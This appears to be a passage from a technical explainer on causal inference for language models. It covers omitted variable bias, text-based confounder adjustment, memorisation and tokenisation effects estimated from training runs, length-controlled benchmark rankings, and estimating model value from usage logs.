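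An embedding is enough only if the text contains all the relevant information and the embedding keeps it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing information. The first is in the text but not in its numerical form. For example, a method that only counts words can't distinguish "actually good, not bad" from "actually bad, not good", because both contain the same words. The second was never in the text, such as the writer's background or the mood of the person who labelled it. The error that results from leaving out relevant variables of either kind is called *omitted variable bias*.

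*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) covers the case where analysts know the confounders during training but have only text when they use the system. Its method uses a language model to write texts from the training records, so the system learns to work with incomplete descriptions.

Lin and colleagues study *distribution shift*, where developers have labelled texts from one source but want to know how well a model will do on unlabelled texts from another. The standard adjustment gives more weight to labelled texts that resemble the unlabelled ones. In causal terms, a text's source is the treatment and the model's error is the outcome. The adjusted estimate will be wrong if the adjustment omits a variable that differs between the two sources and also affects how often the model makes mistakes.

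#### The size of the possible error

Lin and colleagues adapt a bound from earlier work on causal inference:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Suppose a model checks comments for hate speech and misclassifies 10% of ordinary comments and 50% of sarcastic ones. On the first site, 20% of comments are sarcastic, so its error rate is 18%. On the second, 50% are sarcastic, so its error rate is 30%. The numerical representation doesn't capture sarcasm, and the two sites otherwise look the same, so the adjusted estimate for the second site stays at 18%, which is 12 percentage points too low.

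| Term | Meaning | Value here | Can the data show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | How far predictions of the model's error from the representation are off, on average (root mean square) | 0.384 | Yes |
| ν | Typical size (root mean square) of the weights that make the first site resemble the second; it is 1 if the sites look the same | 1 | Yes |
| C_Y | Square root of the share of the unexplained error that the omitted variable would explain | 0.416 | No |
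| C_D | Square root of the proportional increase in ν² if the weights used the omitted variable | 0.75 | No |
| ρ | Correlation between what the omitted variable adds to the error predictions and what it adds to the weights | 1 | No |

C_D is 0.75 because an analyst who knew about sarcasm would give ordinary comments a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and sarcastic ones a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The average squared weight would rise from 1 to 1.5625, an increase of 0.5625, whose square root is 0.75. ρ is 1 because sarcasm is the only omitted variable and raises both the error and the weight. Lin and colleagues print ρ as a squared correlation, but the formula is correct only with the unsquared correlation. The product is 1 × 0.416 × 0.75 × 0.384 × 1 = 0.12, which is the actual bias.

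Given the true values of ρ, C_Y and C_D, the formula gives the exact size of the bias. When these values are unknown, the analyst can get a bound by entering the largest values that seem plausible. With ρ at 1, limits of 0.5 for C_Y and 1 for C_D give a worst-case error rate of 37% on the second site. Lowering the limits to 0.3 for C_Y and 0.5 for C_D gives 24%, which is too optimistic.

#### Who sets the unknown terms

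Lin and colleagues suggest two ways to find plausible values. An analyst can compare the representation with a richer one and measure how much the extra information changes the predictions and the weights. If no richer representation is available, the analyst can delete known features from the existing one and measure the effect of removing them.

Either method gives a benchmark, but neither measures the strength of the missing variables. In the sarcasm example, we would learn little about the effect of sarcasm by deleting a feature for comment length. A richer representation also lacks facts about the writer unless the text reveals them. Somebody who knows how people wrote, selected and labelled the texts has to judge whether the missing variables could be stronger than the benchmark. Publishing the bound for several assumed strengths would let readers judge for themselves.

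#### Experiments under distribution shift

Lin and colleagues applied the bound to GPT-4.1's performance on maths competition problems. The labelled source was MATH, a well-known set that the model had probably seen in training. The two target sets contained altered problems. One mostly changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed. The standard adjustment overestimated the model's performance on both targets, especially the one with changed reasoning.

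They then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's true performance. The match required much stronger omitted variables on the problems with changed reasoning. They repeated the calculation with representations from several language models and word lists. GPT-4.1's own representation left out the least. Most of the others gave a ν² close to 1, which means they hardly distinguished the original problems from those with changed reasoning.

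This measurement is indirect, so any other error in the adjusted estimate, such as badly estimated weights, would also count towards the strength of the omitted variables. For one word list, the estimate of ν² was a large negative number, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets overlapped too little.

They also trained models to minimise the worst-case error instead of the adjusted error. In a semi-synthetic test, they generated labels for Amazon reviews from ten known text features and hid some of the features during training. Over 100 runs, the advantage of worst-case training over standard adjustment grew as the hidden features became more important.

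Two tests used real labels. In the first, a model was trained on sentences whose writers meant them to be positive and tested on sentences meant to be negative, with readers' ratings as the labels. In the second, a hate speech classifier was trained on Reddit comments and tested on comments from the site Gab. The new method beat standard adjustment in both, but its performance peaked when ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 in the first test and 0.06 in the second. Finding these values required labels for the target texts, which developers in this situation would not have.

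### What semi-synthetic tests leave out

In their semi-synthetic tests, Chen and colleagues wrote the formulas for the treatment and the outcome, so several assumptions held automatically. The only hidden confounder was a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the treatment depended on that diagnosis, age and gender, but not on anything in the notes. The outcome was a sum of separate effects, which suits the linear regressions they used. The simulated treatment also guaranteed overlap. The tests show that real notes can sometimes supply usable proxies, but not whether these assumptions hold when real doctors choose the treatment.

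The choice of hidden variable also made the task easier. Chen and colleagues needed to know the true diagnosis, so they used conditions that the hospital had recorded. They chose four of these that a trained classifier could detect well in at least two kinds of note. The notes may contain less evidence of a condition that was never entered in the database, especially if nobody had diagnosed it.

In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) show the same gap between test conditions and real data for a method that corrects biased reports of disaster losses. In their synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, the reporting bias had a constant size and a known direction. They could not assume either for the real records, which also had only partial overlap.

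### Comparisons with randomised trials

A better test is whether adjusting for text brings results from real records closer to those of randomised trials. Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records*, ran this test on cancer treatments, using records for 1,822 patients with prostate cancer and 749 with early lung cancer. They used word counts instead of a large language model to select terms that predicted both the treatment and survival. The word "bladder", for instance, was associated with a higher chance of surgery and a lower chance of survival.

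Zeng and colleagues then estimated *hazard ratios*, which compare the rates of death under two treatments. In all four comparisons, adding the selected terms moved the estimate towards the benchmark. For prostate cancer, the benchmark was a trial of 1,643 men that found no significant difference between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring. The lung cancer trials had only 58 patients and slightly favoured radiotherapy, so the researchers relied on clinical judgement that the two treatments are about equally good.

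This evidence is encouraging but limited. Every benchmark was at or near "no difference", so a method that pulled estimates towards 1 would also have looked successful. Some groups also had few deaths, with only 36 in the comparison of radiotherapy with monitoring for prostate cancer.

Researchers can also create confounding inside a trial. They remove patients at rates that depend on both the treatment and a recorded condition, hide that condition, and test whether the notes help recover the full trial's result. The outcomes are real, but the researchers still decide how the confounding arises. Chen and colleagues considered this approach but couldn't find a suitable trial.

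Records of routine care would avoid that last problem. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected studies that used such records to imitate particular trials, and paired each with its trial. Repeating some of these studies with and without proxies from the patients' notes would show whether the proxies bring the results closer to those of the trials.

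## Training records and usage logs

The surest way to learn how a piece of training text affects a model is to retrain the model without it. This is usually too expensive for a large model, and a different random start would change the model somewhat even if the text were kept, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the text's exact effect on the original model. Researchers therefore work from the records of a single run, which can include the training text, the order in which the model processed it, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training.

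### Word counts in the training text

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" may have learned where Obama was born, or it may pick the place that appears most often near his name. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used back-door adjustment to estimate how much such counts influence answers. They studied 32 models that fill in blanks, such as BERT, and searched the models' training text for three possible shortcuts:

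- **Sentence.** The model repeats a sentence it has read.
- **Pattern.** It gives the answer that most often goes with the wording of the question, whatever the subject.
- **Subject.** It gives the answer that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the question.

To test the subject shortcut, the researchers compared the two terms that appear most often in sentences with each subject. For example, "Safari" appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences and with "Google" in 256. They measured how much more often the model answered with the more frequent term than with the other, adjusting for the counts, which they grouped into five ranges. Because "Apple" is also the right answer to "Safari is a product of", they added questions with a different right answer, such as "Safari was sold to".

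The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points:

| Model | Sentence | Pattern | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.4 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

As a check, Elazar and colleagues repeated the analysis on models with random weights, which had learned nothing from the text. The subject effects were all within half a point of zero, but the pattern effects ranged from −3.5 to +3.6. ALBERT-base's pattern effect of 3.1 could therefore be noise.

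The effects also varied greatly by type of fact. Across 25 versions of BERT-base, the subject effect averaged 58 points for capital cities but only 2 for places of birth, so the shortcut hardly matters for questions like the one about Obama.

Elazar and colleagues could not measure influences missing from their causal graph. They call the assumption that there are none "strong and untestable", and they left it to future work to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the results. One possible confounder is how often the text states the fact in other words. A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France" may be relying on how often the two names share a sentence, or it may have learned the fact and failed to account for the "not". The study also grouped these counts into wide ranges. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany,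 and both counts fall in the top range.

### Memorised passages

Some designs don't need a list of confounders. *Difference-in-differences*, which economists often use to study new laws, compares how two groups change over time. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a passage changes the model's ability to predict it.

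Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint just before the model trains on a batch of passages and another just after. The table gives the average log-probability of each group of passages, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the batch | −5,000 | −4,950 | +50 |
| Passages never used in training | −4,900 | −4,870 | +30 |

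The model improved by 50 points on the passages in the batch and by 30 points on the unused passages. The 30-point gain reflects general improvement at language, so the estimate of memorisation is 50 − 30 = 20 points. If we looked only at the batch, we would attribute all 50 points to memorisation. If we compared only the "after" column, training would seem to have made the model 80 points worse at predicting its own training text, because the passages in the batch were harder from the start.

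Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out in the subtraction, whether or not anybody recorded it. The design instead relies on two assumptions about change:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on the batch, its passages would have improved by the same average amount as the unused ones. This would fail if, for example, the unused set contained more computer code and the model happened to be learning code quickly at the time.
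- **No anticipation.** Training on a passage has no effect before it happens.

Developers usually shuffle the training text, which makes parallel trends plausible. The assumption can hold even when the two sets differ, for instance because developers removed duplicates from only one of them.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training order and checkpoints are public. They sampled about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 unused ones and scored them at 96 checkpoints, 1,000 training steps apart.

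Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect of a batch was stronger early in training and rose and fell with the *learning rate*, which sets how far each batch moves the model's weights. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many batches was no longer statistically detectable, and the most recent batches had the strongest remaining effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite what came before, and that developers should put text they don't want a model to memorise in the earlier batches. An earlier study of Pythia had found that order made no difference, and Lesci and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to different measures and statistics.

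The pattern over time in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model. If this holds for other model families, a developer could use a small model to plan the order of the training data for a large one.

The estimates are averages over groups of passages. An average can be near zero even if the model can still reproduce one page of a batch it has otherwise almost entirely forgotten, so the method can't settle a dispute about a particular copyrighted text. The usual test for a single text is to give the model the start of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. Lesci and colleagues point out that this test assumes the model could not have produced the continuation without training on the passage. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual text but not for a short or predictable one.

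### A cut-off in the vocabulary

Before training, a developer decides which strings of characters get their own token. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one token. Otherwise, the model might read it as "he" and "llo". A perfect model would give the word the same probability either way. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how far real models depart from this.

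Strings in the vocabulary are mostly more common than strings outside it, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. But the usual algorithms add entries one at a time. Byte-pair encoding, for example, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance. If that size is 32,000, the strings ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally common, but only the first gets a token.

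This is a *regression discontinuity* design. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the outcome on both sides of a cut-off and measures the jump between them:

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × (1 if in the vocabulary, otherwise 0)

Here f is the smooth curve, in this case a straight line, and ψ is the effect. The key assumption is *continuity*, meaning that the average outcome would not jump at the cut-off without the difference in tokens. Neighbouring strings are then similar on average in unrecorded ways as well as recorded ones. The assumption would fail if something else changed at rank 32,000, for example if the developer had removed rare names from the list only below that point.

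Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models because developers rarely publish which strings would have been added to the vocabulary next. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability at the cut-off was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. The difference is 2.88 nats (natural-log units), so having its own token made a string about 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

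An untrained model that gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability starts with an effect of about 10 nats, because a string split into two tokens requires two predictions instead of one. In the 57-million-parameter model, the effect dropped sharply in the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew again. The growth surprised the researchers, since a perfect model would show no effect and training should bring the model closer to that. The effect was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, perhaps because strings near that vocabulary's cut-off are common enough for the model to learn them even when they are split.

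Including too few strings makes the estimate noisy, and including too many makes it depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 strings and stable with at least 1,000 on each side. More flexible curves gave similar estimates.

Strictly, the design measures the effect only for strings near the cut-off, which are neither very common nor very rare. Lesci and colleagues think the effect extends further from the cut-off, because the fitted lines are almost flat. They tested only English. If the effect is similar in other languages, it could put some of them at a disadvantage, since multilingual tokenisers tend to split text in less common languages into more pieces.

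### Length and style in model rankings

Developers also need to compare finished models, and many rankings rely on preferences between two answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. *AlpacaEval* instead uses a language model to compare each model's answers with a baseline model's on 805 fixed instructions. A model can rise in either ranking by writing longer answers.

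Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easy this was to exploit. They told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and recorded how often each one beat the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
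| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The last three columns come from a logistic regression, which passes a sum of terms through the S-shaped curve used earlier to turn it into a probability:

P(model wins) = logistic(model + length difference + instruction)

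After fitting the three terms, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what it would have been if both answers had been equally long. GPT-4's June 2023 version, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places.

Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Agreement with Arena is an odd test of length control, since the Arena ranking did not adjust for length and its voters turned out to favour long answers too.

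The length adjustment created a new way to inflate win rates. Dubois and colleagues took weak answers from GPT-4 and cut all but the best down to a few characters. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on the length term reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original rate.

Arena adopted a similar method in 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the regression behind the ranking: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. Length mattered far more than the other features. After controlling for all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini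 fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Arena still publishes a style-controlled ranking of text models. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the data, a maintainer added it.

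#### Is length a confounder or a mediator?

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call answer length a confounder, but add that the definition of a confounder is partly open to interpretation. Dubois and colleagues mostly call it an undesirable mediator. If the model is the cause and the vote is the outcome, length is a mediator, as running the code was in the background section. Adjusting for length removes part of the model's effect, and whether that is desirable depends on why long answers win.

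Suppose users approve or reject single answers from two models:

| | Long answers | Approval if long | Approval if short | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Model B | 20% | 90% | 50% | 58% |

Model A leads by 24 points overall but has no lead among answers of the same length. Users may like long answers, and A may pad its text. Or users may care only whether an answer is right, and long answers may be right more often because they work through the problem. In that case A is the better model, and controlling for length would hide its whole advantage. Both explanations would produce exactly this table, so no regression on model, length and approval can show which is correct. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give written-out reasoning as their example.

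Length can confound estimates of how much an answer's quality influences votes. If a developer's training methods make answers both better and longer, a back-door path runs from quality back to the training, then to length and then to the vote. Adjusting for length blocks that path. But if answers are good because they work through the problem, adjusting for length also removes some of the differences in quality.

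The raw ranking shows which model voters prefer when each writes at its usual length, while the controlled ranking estimates a controlled direct effect, the preference that would remain if both models wrote answers of equal length. The controlled ranking would be more useful to a company that plans to set the length itself. Its estimate requires that nothing unrecorded influences both length and votes, and it doesn't measure "intrinsic ability", which is how Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the adjusted scores.

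Researchers can learn more by changing the length directly, as Dubois and colleagues did with their prompts. Claude 2.1's length-controlled score still rose from 18.2% to 30.3% when it was prompted for more detail. Either the detail made its answers better, or the regression had not fully removed the judge's bias toward length. Telling these apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so the judge's verdict is a poor substitute for such a measure.

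### Logs of models that users chose

Arena users don't choose which models answer them. In ordinary use they do, which brings back the confounding from the example of models A and B. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe readers who like concise summaries, choose a model known for them and then rate it highly. They propose combining three sources of data:

- **The log (OBS)** is large, but users chose their own models.
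- **The experiment (EXP)** is small, and chance decided which model each user got.
- **The simulator (SIM)** runs any model again on a stored prompt and records what it writes, without a user to score the result.

Suppose models A and B have the same number of users. Some users rate summaries generously and others strictly, but nobody has recorded which users are which. Generous users rate short summaries 0.9 and long ones 0.8, while strict users rate them 0.5 and 0.4. Model A writes short summaries 90% of the time, and model B does so 10% of the time. Generous users make up 20% of A's users and 80% of B's.

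| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the log | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Replayed summaries, scored from the log | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Replayed summaries, scored from the experiment | 0.69 | 0.61 |

In the first row, B is well ahead because its users are generous. The second row is meant to correct for this by using the log's average score for each kind of summary. This also fails, because most short summaries in the log went to A's strict users, which lowers the average for short summaries to 0.60, compared with 0.70 for long ones.

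In the experiment, both kinds of summary go to an even mix of users, and the averages are 0.7 for short and 0.6 for long. The simulator shows how often each model writes each kind. A's value is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69, and B's is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.61. In general, with x for the prompt, a for the model and m for its output:

value of model a on prompt x = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that the simulator produces

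Here r(x, m) is the average score in the experiment for output m on prompt x. Averaging over prompts gives the model's overall value.

The log doesn't appear in this formula. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator together identify the values, and that the log can only reduce the error of the estimates. They describe the experiment and the simulator as both necessary, but the experiment could identify the same values alone, because it randomised the models and averaging each model's scores would be enough. The simulator uses the scores more efficiently, because it allows a user's score for one of B's short summaries to also help estimate the value of A.

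#### What the method assumes

The proof relies on five numbered assumptions:

1. **Randomisation.** In the experiment, the choice of model is unrelated to anything hidden about the user.
2. **A faithful simulator.** It produces outputs with the same probabilities as the live system, and only outputs that could also have occurred in the experiment.
3. **Consistent scoring.** The same user would score the same output on the same prompt in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model.
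4. **Single-round use.** Once the prompt and the model are fixed, nothing hidden about the user influences the output.
5. **Representative prompts.** The prompts in the experiment come from the population that the analyst cares about.

The causal graph also encodes the assumption that a model affects the score only through its output. This assumption would fail if users could see the model's name and rated famous brands higher, or if they gave a model a lower score for responding slowly.

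The fourth assumption fails for conversations with more than one turn. An expert and a beginner may start with the same question, but they will reply differently to the first answer, and their replies change what the model writes next. Replaying the first prompt can't reproduce these later turns. The assumption also fails for a system that remembers earlier sessions, unless the analyst stores those memories as part of the prompt.

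#### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators that differ in how they use the log. They tested them on 48 news articles, each with one stored summary from each of 20 systems, which a language model had scored for qualities such as faithfulness and conciseness. They then simulated four types of user, a log in which these users chose their systems, and a randomised experiment. *Regret* is the score lost by following an estimator's recommendation for each article instead of using the best system. The last two columns are averages over 48 combinations of settings:

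| Estimator | What it takes from the log | What it takes from the experiment | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Scores, pooled with the experiment's | Scores, and the weight to give the log | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Scores | Nothing | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Nothing | Scores | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | A first prediction of each score | A correction to that prediction | 3.21 | 7.9% |
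| CVCI-Residual | A first prediction, and data on its errors | Data on its errors, and the weight to give the log | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | A compact description of each output | Scores, predicted from that description | 5.62 | 77.6% |

CVCI did best. The log alone came second, although the theory gives no guarantee for it. The simulated confounding probably had little effect on which summary looked best. If so, this benchmark is a mild test of how well CVCI handles confounding.

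The differences between methods are also small compared with the noise. With 20 experimental scores, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 log entries and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000. EXP-Only doesn't use the log, so this difference of 0.003 is probably due to chance, and it is larger than the 0.002 gap between EXP-Only and CVCI in the runs with the larger log. With 200 experimental scores, EXP-Only did slightly better than CVCI for both log sizes.

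No estimator was best on every measure. When Jin and Syrgkanis switched to a scoring rule that gave high marks only to nearly perfect summaries, EXP-Only had lower regret than CVCI (0.038 against 0.042). Representation-EXP was the worst at choosing a system for each article, but in a separate comparison of four of the methods, it gave the most accurate estimates of each system's average value.

It also did well on real programming problems, as long as the score depended mainly on whether a fix was small and focused, since its compact description recorded such features. When the weight on whether the fix worked rose above about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the methods that learned from the log's scores did better. An analyst would therefore need to know what the score depends on before choosing an estimator.

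The summaries, program fixes and their scores were real, but both benchmarks used simulated logs and experiments. Nobody has yet tested the method on a company's own log alongside a randomised trial of the same models. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.
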